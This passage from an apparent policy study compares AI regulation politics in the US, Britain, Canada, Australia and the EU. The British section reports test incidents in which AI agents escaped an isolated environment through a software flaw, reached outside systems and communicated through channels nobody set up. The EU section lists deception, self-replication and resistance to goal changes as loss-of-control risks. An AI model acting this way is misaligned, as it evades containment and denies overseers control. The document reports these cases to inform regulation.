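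However, identifiable victims were not enough to secure an exemption. The groups that succeeded all had backers whom Republican leaders needed to satisfy. Job applicants who suffer discrimination and workers whose employers monitor or replace them are easy to identify, and civil rights groups and unions spoke for them. Neither the applicants nor the workers received an exemption, and Trump singled out Colorado's discrimination law for criticism. The exemptions for data centres and for states' own use of AI protect the powers of state and local governments more than any group of victims.

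There is also little evidence that anyone asked for an exemption for frontier laws and was refused. MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption* reports that ARI's president, Brad Carson, said there was "room for a debate" about overriding a targeted set of state laws if Congress also passed a federal framework. Advocates who hoped to defeat the whole ban, or to trade it for federal rules, had little reason to seek a narrow exemption.

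### States' rights, Senate rules and party votes

Many opponents would have objected to the ban whatever the state laws were about. The Republican governors complained that Congress would "strip the right of any state to regulate this technology", and the National Conference of State Legislatures (2025) told senators that the ban undermined state authority. This concern for state authority helps explain why so many Republicans opposed a Republican proposal, and why later versions exempted zoning and the states' own use of AI. It does not explain why child safety received an exemption and frontier models did not, since the argument for state authority applies to both.

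White House officials responded that AI development was "inherently interstate", with consequences for foreign policy and national security. A pathogen designed with a Californian company's model would not stop at the state border, so even people who take the risk seriously could reasonably favor federal control. The case would be stronger if the administration had proposed federal duties to replace the state ones, but it proposed expertise and consultation, and advised Congress not to create a new body to regulate AI. The security framing had brought research on controlling AI into the Action Plan, and officials now used it to argue for removing the only binding state rules on frontier risk.

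Senate procedure shaped the ban but did not defeat it. On 21 June the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, decided that Cruz's provision complied with the Byrd Rule, CFO Dive reported. The attempt to pass the ban through the defence bill, to which that rule does not apply, also failed. Procedure may still have mattered indirectly, because Republicans could use a budget bill to attach conditions to federal money but would have struggled to include national child safety rules in it. Blackburn said Congress should not block the states until it had passed such rules, so the procedure made it harder to satisfy her.

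Party arithmetic in the Senate explains more. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats and could lose three votes on a measure that every Democrat opposed, because Vance, as vice-president, could break a tie. By the evening of 30 June at least four Republicans publicly opposed the ban: Blackburn, Susan Collins, Rand Paul and Josh Hawley, who had earlier supported federal licensing of advanced models. Cruz therefore had good reason to seek Blackburn's vote, and Arnold and Bullock noticed that the compromise seemed written specifically for her. Tennessee's musicians and the parents she had worked with had a Republican senator whose vote Cruz needed, while the unions and civil rights groups mostly relied on Democrats, who would vote against the ban anyway.

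## Copyright and privacy disputes and stalled AI bills in Britain, Canada and Australia, 2022–2026

Between 2022 and 2024, the governments of Britain, Canada and Australia proposed national rules for advanced AI, but none of the proposals became law. Each became tied to an older dispute about copyright or privacy, much more closely in Britain and Canada than in Australia.

### Labour's plan for compulsory testing

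Labour won Britain's July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ministers planned a short bill. The Guardian later reported that the bill would have made companies hand over large language models to the AI Safety Institute for testing, and that ministers wanted it because they feared advanced models could endanger humanity. In November 2024, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that the bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and make the institute more independent of ministers.

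The British plan was modest compared with California's SB 1047, because ministers mainly wanted to turn an existing practice into a legal duty. It still counts against the exclusion explanation, because a government that talked constantly about economic growth chose catastrophic risk as the main subject of its first AI bill. But ministers never published a draft, so nobody can check whether the bill named loss of control or which duties they removed during drafting.

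### Eleven thousand responses on copyright

The British dispute over text and data mining began before Labour's plan. In June 2022, Conservative ministers proposed letting anyone mine copyrighted works for any purpose, with no opt-out for right-holders. Musicians and publishers objected, and in February 2023 a minister told Parliament that the government would not go ahead. Officials then tried to broker a voluntary code between AI companies and right-holders, but the talks failed a year later.

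Labour reopened the question on 17 December 2024 with a ten-week consultation. The government preferred an exception with an opt-out, like Article 4 of the EU's copyright directive. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) counted just over 11,500 responses. The table shows which option people chose in the online survey, as reported in DSIT's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025).

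| Option | Share of the 10,112 online responses |
|---|---|
| Require licences in all cases | 88% |
| Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| Allow mining unless right-holders opt out (the government's preference) | 3% |
| Allow all mining, with no opt-out | 0.5% |
| No preference given | 1.5% |

Only about 300 people in the online survey supported the government's own proposal. The percentages leave out some 1,400 emails, which DSIT says generally expressed the same views. More than 3,000 responses followed campaigners' templates, and most responses came from creators and the creative industries. The 88 per cent therefore reflects how well a threatened group had organised and is poor evidence of public opinion as a whole. Officials nevertheless took the responses seriously. The government had promised that people, not software, would read every one, and about 80 officials did so.

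Most technology companies preferred one of the two exceptions. However, some AI developers and researchers disliked the opt-out version because it was stricter than other countries' rules, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ministers had designed the proposal to balance innovation and protection, but it had few enthusiastic supporters on either side.

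In a survey published in March 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, 88 per cent of people thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. The figure happens to be the same as the earlier one, but the question was different. The survey's sample was designed to represent the public, so it is better evidence of public opinion than the consultation. But "serious harm" covers much more than catastrophe, and the people who agreed had not organised to press ministers for such a power.

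### The Lords amend a data bill

Creators soon turned to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which dealt mainly with data sharing, digital identity checks and changes to data protection law. Ministers had not intended it to cover AI training. In January 2025, the House of Lords added amendments by Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits as an independent peer. These would have made AI developers follow British copyright law and reveal what their web crawlers collected. The government removed the amendments in the Commons, where it had a large majority.

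Kidron then proposed a narrower duty on developers to disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The Lords supported it by 272 votes to 125 on 12 May and, after the Commons rejected it, supported another version by 289 to 118 a week later. The two houses disagreed until June, which is unusually long for a government bill. The settlement, described in the law firm Wiggin's *AI and copyright government publishes progress statement following consultation*, required ministers to publish an economic impact assessment of the consultation's options and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development.

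Section 136 of the Act gave ministers nine months to produce the report and specified topics it had to cover, including disclosure, licensing and enforcement. Creators had wanted a right to information and instead got a legal deadline for the report. No comparable law required ministers to report on frontier models or explain what had happened to the bill on testing them.

### One bill for safety and copyright

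On 7 June 2025, while the Lords and Commons were still arguing over the data bill, the Guardian reported that Kyle intended to put AI safety and copyright into one "comprehensive" bill in the next parliamentary session. This would delay the safety rules by at least a year. A future AI bill gave ministers something to offer the peers who were holding up the data bill. But safety rules that would affect only a handful of companies now depended on settling a copyright dispute that involved musicians, publishers and software firms across the country.

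Ministers published the copyright report on 18 March 2026, the last day the Act allowed. They no longer preferred a copyright exception with an opt-out, and they would not introduce reforms "until we are confident that they will meet our objectives". They wrote that evidence on how copyright affected AI development in Britain was limited, and that nobody knew how much investment a reform would attract. This undermined the innovation argument for their original proposal. The legal change they did recommend was to remove an unusual protection for works that a computer generates without a human author.

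The report gave creators relief from a change they feared, but few new protections. In August 2026, ministers responded to Phelan's petition for compulsory disclosure of training data, *Protect creators' rights*, by promising to look at best practice. Two months later Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, asked a minister in a letter who was now responsible for the subject (*AI and copyright*, House of Commons, 2026). She also asked when the government would begin a consultation on digital replicas that it had scheduled for that summer.

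| Date | Rules for frontier models | Copyright |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | Ministers plan a short bill on testing | Consultation opens |
| February 2025 | Ministers postpone the bill and rename the institute | Consultation closes |
| June 2025 | Kyle plans a single, larger bill | Data Act requires a report within nine months |
| March 2026 | No bill | Ministers abandon their preferred option and postpone reform |
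| October–November 2026 | Ministers consider loss of control in a cyber security bill and seek an international agreement | A committee chair asks which minister is responsible |

### Was Washington the cause?

The other reported reason for the delay was that ministers wanted to align with President Trump's new administration, according to three Labour sources cited by the Guardian in February 2025. The government had been expected to introduce the AI bill before Christmas. Ministers feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies, and they had just joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit declaration.

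The order of events supports this account of the first postponement. Kyle promised legislation in the same week that Trump won the election, and ministers delayed it soon after Trump took office. Ministers talked about growth and innovation throughout, so a change in their language can't explain the delay. Copyright can't explain it either, because Kyle's idea of combining the subjects came four months later. However, the account relies on anonymous party sources, one of whom also suggested that ministers had no firm proposals for the bill. If so, it might have been delayed whoever had won the US election.

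Copyright better explains the second postponement, since the larger bill could hardly appear before the report Parliament had demanded. After March 2026, however, ministers could have separated the two subjects again and introduced the original bill. They did not, and a new session of Parliament began that year without it. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes a government still struggling in October to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

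Ministers wanted to please Trump partly because they wanted American investment, so the innovation frame and their interest in good relations with Washington favoured the same policy. Yet their commitment to growth was compatible with a frontier AI bill in November 2024 but not in February 2025, after the US presidency had changed hands. That pattern fits an explanation based on interests and events better than one based on the frame alone.

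### From AI safety to AI security

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, which was largely true of its research on dangerous capabilities.

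The institute kept working on misalignment after its name changed, even though a security frame usually favours misuse over misalignment and all the examples Kyle stressed involved people using AI to hurt others. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), still gave the institute the job of working with developers "to strengthen security and alignment before models are released".

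The subjects Kyle removed were familiar and had identifiable victims. In 2023, critics of extinction warnings had predicted that a focus on extreme risks would draw attention away from discrimination, and the British government did drop bias from the remit of its main AI research body while keeping loss of control. But the extinction warnings may have had little to do with that decision. Trump and Vance had attacked rules on bias and online speech, so Kyle had a diplomatic reason to distance the institute from both subjects.

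The institute gained no legal power along with its new name, so testing remained voluntary.

### Loss of control enters a cyber security bill

In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute reported incidents in which their AI agents had acted in unintended ways. Narayan told Parliament that one agent had used an unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. Others had gained access to outside systems, and in one case hundreds of agents had communicated for several days through channels that nobody had set up. He added that the incidents all happened during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced, and that known security measures would almost certainly have prevented them.

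These incidents linked loss of control to specific events and affected organisations for the first time. On 12 October ministers said they would consider addressing it through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) names "AI loss of control risk, where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". Officials would also look at how to identify and report near misses. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* (Woollacott, 2026), an account of the plans, describes frontier AI as "a question of national security" and also one of democratic power.

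Framing loss of control as a security problem brought it close to a British statute for the first time, but the choice of bill affects who would have to act. The bill sets security duties for essential services such as hospitals and water companies, and extends them to data centres and firms that manage other organisations' computers. Most of these organisations might be targeted by a runaway agent, but few train agents. Narayan himself said that every organisation affected in the summer had met its own country's cyber security standards. The people running the agents controlled most of the measures that would have prevented the incidents.

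Narayan advised developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." California's legislators had tried to write a similar requirement into law with SB 1047.

A committee of MPs from three parties wanted to go much further. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, points out that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and lists ten gaps. For example, the state had no statutory right of access to models and no power to stop their deployment, and developers had no general duty to report incidents. The committee also found that controls were insufficient on models that companies use internally, a subject ministers had mostly left to the companies.

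The committee justified these demands with an argument about growth. The MPs wrote that people and businesses would not adopt AI unless they trusted it, and that recent incidents had damaged that trust. The European Commission had used the same reasoning in 2020 to support rules on familiar harms. The British version shows that politicians can also use the language of innovation to ask for expensive duties on catastrophic risk, which we would not expect from the selection explanation. But the committee had no power to legislate, and ministers had not adopted its recommendations by early December.

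By then Andy Burnham was prime minister, and on 30 November he told senior MPs that humans must always retain control over AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) summarises his warning that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He wanted to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to get other countries to agree on human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and the use of AI for good. At home, he set up a cabinet committee on AI, promised to pass the cyber security bill and noted that the Budget had added £500 million for cyber defences, frontier AI testing and the protection of public services. He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation.

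Burnham announced no bill on frontier models. Khan (2026) reports in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that the government had refused a few weeks earlier to commit to an AI bill or regulator, despite Labour's manifesto. Khan also notes that Burnham had changed his tone quickly, having previously needed persuading that the cabinet should have an AI minister. One reason for the change was a cyberattack, probably involving AI tools, on the Department for Work and Pensions, Britain's benefits ministry.

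Two and a half years after Labour's manifesto, developers in Britain still had no duty to submit a model for testing. In Kingdon's terms, loss of control was now at the top of the policy agenda, but no decision window had opened for a law on frontier AI. A simple version of the exclusion explanation, in which risks go unregulated because framing keeps them off the agenda, would have predicted a law once the prime minister himself described the risk as a danger to humanity's control over its machines.

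### Canada's AI act inside a privacy bill

Canada had a draft AI law before Britain or Australia. On 16 June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT, the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, introduced Bill C-27. The bill would have replaced Canada's privacy law for businesses, created a tribunal for privacy cases, and enacted the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. An earlier version of the privacy reform had lapsed when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau called an election in 2021. Champagne added the AI act when he revived the reform.

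The AI act would have required the people responsible for a "high-impact" system to assess and reduce its risks, monitor it and publish a description of it. The government left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations. The text defined harm as physical or psychological harm, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual, and it dealt separately with biased output. This definition would have covered a disaster that killed thousands of people, since each of them was an individual. But it reads like privacy law because it starts from one person with a complaint, and the text did not mention weapons or a system escaping human control.

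Under the bill, anyone who knowingly or recklessly made available a system likely to cause serious harm could have gone to prison if the harm occurred, and a company could have been fined up to the greater of C$25 million or 5 per cent of its worldwide revenue. The minister could also have ordered a company to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Legislators who wanted to address catastrophic risk could have built on these powers.

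In autumn 2023, after ChatGPT had changed the debate, Champagne proposed amendments that listed seven kinds of high-impact use: employment, access to services, biometrics, online content, health care, the courts and policing. The amendments would also have added separate duties for general-purpose systems. Like the EU's AI Act, the Canadian act was moving from a list of uses towards rules for the models themselves.

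The House of Commons industry committee heard evidence on Bill C-27 as a whole. Privacy specialists discussed consent, children's data and whether the law should call privacy a fundamental right. On AI, many witnesses complained that the government had consulted too few people, left the main definitions for later and put the proposed AI commissioner inside the department responsible for promoting the industry. Creators' groups wanted developers to disclose their training data. Yoshua Bengio warned the committee about much more capable systems and urged it to act quickly, but little of the testimony concerned extreme risk.

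Several critics wanted Parliament to separate the AI act from the privacy reform. The Speaker had already let MPs vote on the AI act separately at an early stage, and a majority had supported it, so the innovation argument did not stop it from advancing. The committee began reviewing the bill clause by clause in April 2024. It started with the privacy provisions, got stuck in a dispute about the proposed tribunal, and never reached the AI act.

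On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced that he would resign, and Parliament was prorogued, which ended every unfinished government bill. The AI act, already delayed by its place behind the privacy clauses, lapsed without being voted down. This is strong evidence that events shaped the outcome. Even a separate AI bill might have failed, because a dispute over government documents had blocked most business in the House since the previous September.

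The innovation frame may better explain why the act did not return. Mark Carney won the April 2025 election and appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister for AI. Solomon said in June that Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", and that he would not simply bring back the old act. Canada kept its AI Safety Institute, which Trudeau's government had launched in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Like the British institute, it could study dangerous models but not forbid them.

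### Australia makes two decisions in five weeks

In September 2024, after a 2023 consultation on responsible AI, Australia's industry minister, Ed Husic, proposed ten mandatory guardrails. Developers and deployers would have had to manage risks, test their systems, ensure that people could intervene, keep records and show that they complied. The guardrails would have applied to AI in high-risk settings such as hiring and health care, and to advanced general-purpose models, whose developers could not foresee every use.

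Husic lost his post after the May 2025 election, although Labor stayed in power. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, published an interim report on data and digital technology. The commission recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had looked for gaps in existing law. It also asked whether Australia should adopt a copyright exception for text and data mining, which the technology industry wanted. Scott Farquhar, a co-founder of the software company Atlassian, had argued that the exception would bring in billions of dollars of investment.

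The government sided with the industry on mandatory guardrails but not on copyright. On 26 October 2025 the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled out a text and data mining exception, which musicians, authors, publishers and news companies had campaigned against, and asked an expert group to look at licensing instead. On 2 December the new industry minister, Tim Ayres, released a National AI Plan without the mandatory guardrails. Under the plan, Australia would rely on its existing laws and regulators, and a new AI Safety Institute would test advanced systems and advise on gaps.

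The same advisers made the innovation argument to the government twice in one year, and it accepted the argument only once, so the framing alone cannot explain the difference. Creators had a legal right and organisations to defend it. Academics and consumer groups supported the guardrails, but no large industry stood to lose money without them. Dropping the guardrails does not show that ministers particularly objected to rules on catastrophic risk, because the guardrails would also have protected job applicants and patients.

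The Australian case supports the selection explanation more directly than the British case does. Husic's paper publicly proposed testing and proof of compliance, and Ayres's plan replaced them with a body that studied risks and imposed no duties. The main limitation is that the paper was a consultation proposal, and Australia never had a bill from which these requirements could be removed.

| | Britain | Canada | Australia |
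|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed rules for advanced AI | Compulsory testing of the most powerful models | Duties for high-impact systems, later for general-purpose ones too | Ten guardrails for high-risk uses and general-purpose models |
| Older dispute | Copyright | Privacy | Copyright |
| How the two were connected | Ministers planned a joint bill | Both were in Bill C-27 | The same advisers reviewed both |
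| Fate of the AI rules | No bill by December 2026 | Lapsed in January 2025 | Dropped in December 2025 |
| Fate of the older dispute | No exception and no new right to disclosure | Privacy reform lapsed too | No exception |
| Public body for advanced AI | AI Security Institute | Canadian AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |

Whatever the framing or the money involved, creators in Britain and Australia benefited when governments did nothing, because existing law already required permission for much of the copying they objected to. Inaction was a loss for people worried about misalignment, since existing law did not require anyone to test a model. Creators had much less success when they needed a new law, as when the House of Lords tried and failed to secure disclosure requirements. Some of the apparent preference for addressing familiar harms over catastrophic ones may therefore be a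 preference for leaving the law unchanged.

### What members of 33 parliaments talked about

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) gives a broader picture of how politicians describe AI, drawing on 1,514,950 speeches made between January 2023 and April 2026 in 33 national parliaments, including those of Britain, Canada and Australia. A keyword search found 19,411 speeches that might be about AI. A language model then picked out 5,317 that connected AI or automation with work and recorded what each speaker wanted done.

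| Response | Share of all responses mentioned |
|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation for workers | 2.3% |

The figures cover only speeches about AI and work, so they don't measure how often parliaments discussed catastrophic risk. A speech warning about biological weapons or loss of control would not be counted unless it also mentioned jobs, skills or productivity. The sample also leaves out upper houses, including the House of Lords, where peers fought hardest for disclosure of training data.

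Within debates about work, the largest topic under regulation was copyright, the creative industries and the media, at 36.1 per cent. Protecting workers from displacement came next at 27.2 per cent, followed by regulation that its supporters described as compatible with innovation, at 23.7 per cent, and the surveillance and management of workers by software, at only 13 per cent. Chueri and Törnberg call copyright a "legacy concern" that generative AI has revived. Politicians looking for something to regulate seem to have begun with a dispute they already knew, as they did in Britain. But the researchers used software to group summaries of the speeches into these topics, which they treat as an aid to interpretation. Their four main categories are more reliable, because the model's labels agreed closely with those of human coders.

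Party made a large difference. Radical-left speakers mostly described AI as a threat and asked for regulation, while conservatives, liberals and the radical right mostly described it as an opportunity. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often but still leaned towards enabling AI. The Labour government in Britain and the Labor government in Australia roughly fit that description, since both kept warning about AI's risks after putting off or dropping binding rules.

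Chueri and Törnberg also found that parties in government were somewhat more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity and to favour investment, after allowing for party family, country and year. They do not claim that taking office causes the change, because they compared speakers rather than following the same party from opposition into power. British Labour promised binding rules for frontier developers while in opposition, then postponed them in office to avoid discouraging those developers from investing in Britain.

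## Europe's code of practice and the loosening of its digital laws, 2025–2026

Unlike Britain, Canada and Australia, the European Union already had binding rules for the most capable models. The AI Act stated these rules briefly and left the detail to a code of practice, which developers could sign to help show that they complied. The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, so researchers can compare how the same companies responded, within a few weeks, to duties on copyright, a familiar dispute, and on catastrophic risk.

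### A thousand contributors with unequal access

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, opened the drafting in September 2024. It appointed independent chairs to lead four working groups, three of which wrote the safety chapter. These chairs describe themselves as AI experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* page. One was Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement in 2023. The drafters therefore included a well-placed advocate on catastrophic risk, just as the Parliament had one on data protection, Jan Philipp Albrecht, when it worked on the GDPR.

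More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed to the code, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), but they did not have equal access. Developers attended separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants sent written comments and joined large online meetings. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave big technology companies a privileged position. The chairs needed to know what developers could do in practice, but the workshops also gave companies a chance to argue for lighter duties.

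### Discrimination leaves the compulsory list

Each draft listed the systemic risks that every signatory with a top-tier model would have to assess.

| Version | Risks that signatories must always assess | Treatment of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Compulsory |
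| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Optional |
| Final code, July 2025 | The same four as in the third draft | Signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights, but decide whether they are systemic |

The second draft, in December 2024, still included large-scale illegal discrimination on the compulsory list. When a later draft dropped it, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act, including Brando Benifei, wrote to the Commission that a voluntary code must not narrow a law that legislators had passed. The final code partly addressed their objection.

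The change had a legal basis in the Act, which defines systemic risk as specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the largest models. Small, simple models can also discriminate, so the risk is not specific to the largest ones. The Act addresses discrimination separately, through its duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit. But eight months after the third draft, the Commission proposed postponing those duties.

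The Act mentions loss of control only in a non-binding recital, but the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) makes it one of the four compulsory risks. The chapter defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The possible causes it lists include misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to changes in its goals. Few official documents address misalignment so directly. The exclusion explanation cannot account for this change, because the chapter was drafted during a European campaign for competitiveness, and the risk removed from the list was a familiar one with identifiable victims.

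### What a signatory promises

Under the copyright chapter, developers should adopt a copyright policy, avoid piracy sites when collecting web data, respect machine-readable opt-outs, try to prevent outputs that infringe copyright, and handle complaints from rights holders. Under the transparency chapter, they should fill in a standard form about each model. Both chapters apply to developers of general-purpose models of any size.

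The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, but it is much more demanding. Signatories write a safety framework, test their models, usually bring in independent evaluators, protect models from theft, and report serious incidents. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of the company's control. California's SB 53 might not require them to report a model copying itself in this way.

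Signatories also promise not to continue developing or releasing a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable. That resembles the release ban in California's vetoed SB 1047, except that each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office can challenge those criteria, but companies have considerable freedom in setting them.

The drafters did remove some burdens. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has two commitments for all developers and 16 more for those with systemic-risk models, and it drops the performance indicators that would have let outsiders measure compliance. The final code keeps two commitments for all developers but has only ten for those with systemic-risk models. Part of that drop comes from merging commitments, so comparing the totals overstates how much lighter the code became. The selection explanation predicts that the indicators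 would be dropped, but it also predicts that outside evaluators and the promise to stop would be dropped, and both remained.

### Who signed and who refused

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

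When xAI announced its decision in July 2025, it said it supported AI safety but called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and said the copyright provisions went too far. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe.

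xAI's choice is the clearest evidence of which duties a developer found burdensome. It used the innovation argument against the copyright rules but accepted the safety chapter, which covers loss of control and is much longer and more demanding. One likely reason is that leading developers already tested for dangerous capabilities and published safety frameworks, so the safety chapter added little to their costs. Many companies were defending copyright lawsuits, however, and a promise about what training data they collected could restrict every later model or help a plaintiff.

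However, one company's choice doesn't prove a general rule. Musk had signed the pause letter and supported SB 1047, so his beliefs may explain xAI's decision better than costs do. Meta refused to sign any of the chapters, so its refusal is no evidence of how it ranked them. Many of the 21 signatories are small firms whose models pose no systemic risk, so the safety chapter places no burden on them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they can sign it voluntarily.

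A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does, as xAI must for transparency and copyright. While xAI found the copyright chapter too strict, right-holders found it too weak to protect them. In July 2025 a broad coalition of creators' and publishers' organisations said that the code and the Commission's related documents betrayed the aims of the Act.

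### Draghi's argument

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, formerly Italy's prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He attributed much of Europe's productivity gap with the United States to Europe's weak technology sector. Like Bradford, he blamed that weakness partly on scarce capital and a fragmented market, but he also blamed regulation. He counted about 100 laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He also criticised the AI Act's extra duties for models above a threshold of computing power, because some leading models already exceeded it.

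A year later, in a speech in September 2025, Draghi said that the code of practice had helped to clarify developers' responsibilities. He wanted to pause the next stage of the rules, on high-risk uses, "until we better understand the drawbacks". So the best-known advocate of European competitiveness was no longer asking for relief from the rules that covered catastrophic risk.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, requested a two-year pause on the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. Mistral signed the code of practice soon afterwards, and the general-purpose duties took effect that August as planned.

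### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of changes to many digital laws, split into two regulations. One would amend the AI Act, and the other would amend laws on privacy, data and cybersecurity. In its *Explanatory Memorandum*, the Commission starts its case for the first regulation with a promise to strengthen competitiveness and lighten regulatory burdens while keeping the highest standards. By June 2026 it had proposed ten such "omnibus" packages, which extended beyond AI to subjects such as farming and chemicals, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release on the website of the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

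The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) would have postponed the duties on high-risk uses until technical standards were ready or a final deadline passed. These standards cover matters such as how to test a hiring tool for bias. European standards bodies were running late, and without the standards companies would have had to guess what the law required.

The second regulation would change the GDPR in three ways that matter for AI:

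- Companies could rely on their "legitimate interests", instead of consent, to develop and run AI with personal data, although people could object.
- Sensitive data, such as health information, could remain in a training set if removing it took disproportionate effort.
- Information would not count as personal data for a company that had no reasonable means of identifying the person.

The last change would narrow the law's scope, and in February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged legislators to reject it. As of 1 July 2026, this second regulation still had to go through the legislative process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

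### What legislators adopted

The AI regulation moved faster. Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The member states approved it on 29 June. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

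| Subject | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Law adopted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Duties start when standards are ready, by December 2027 at the latest | Duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Duties start when standards are ready, by August 2028 at the latest | Duties start on 2 August 2028, and machinery moves to its own safety law |
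| Systems in a high-risk area that the developer judges harmless | No need to register | Developer must register, but with less information |
| AI training for staff | Governments encourage it | Companies must support it, without guaranteeing any level of knowledge |
| Sensitive data used to detect bias | Allowed where necessary | Allowed only where strictly necessary |
| Sexual images of real people without consent, and child abuse images | No new rule | Ban on AI systems that make them, from 2 December 2026 |
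| Models with systemic risk | Duties unchanged | Duties unchanged |

Several of the restored safeguards match requests the data protection authorities made in a joint opinion in January 2026. These authorities, which had helped shape the GDPR, evidently still had influence when the political mood favoured deregulation.

The ban on sexual images was a response to events on the social network X. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X after manipulated sexual images appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The tool involved was xAI's Grok. Legislators added the ban to a bill meant to reduce regulation, so the competitiveness frame did not prevent a new prohibition once there were visible victims and a bill they could add it to. The ban covers a system built for another purpose only if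 it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lacks reasonable safeguards.

The new law makes one small change affecting the code, removing the Commission's power to give a code of practice "general validity" throughout the EU by a formal act. Developers can still rely on the code if the Commission judges it adequate, but the Commission has lost one possible way of extending it to companies that refuse to sign.

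### Simplification or a loss of rights?

Before the proposal appeared, 127 civil society organisations and trade unions called it the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in the EU's history. Merve Hickok's warning about unsafe AI systems was part of the same campaign. Critics argued that the Commission was treating rights as paperwork and giving companies that had resisted the original laws a second chance to weaken them.

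The Commission replied that companies would follow the same standards with less duplication, and estimated that the digital package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. In the final law, lawmakers similarly promised simpler compliance "without reducing the level of protection". This claim has some support. Much of the text deals with overlapping inspections and forms for small firms, and some of it strengthens enforcement. For instance, the AI Office gains the power to inspect the premises of companies that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models.

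But a protection that starts 16 months late is a reduction for anyone a biased hiring tool rejects in the meantime. The delay can last much longer for some products, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in 2027 could therefore sell it unchanged for years without meeting the requirements, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. The critics' description fits the privacy proposals and the delay better than the rest of the AI law.

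Neither side argued much about catastrophic risk. Critics concentrated on the protections that the package threatened, which covered privacy, discrimination and surveillance. They did not need to defend the duties on the most advanced models because the Commission had not proposed to weaken them.

### Why the rules for the largest models survived

The EU postponed rules on hiring, credit and education while keeping those on biological weapons and loss of control. Under the exclusion explanation, a campaign for competitiveness should have done the opposite and removed rules on the least familiar risks first.

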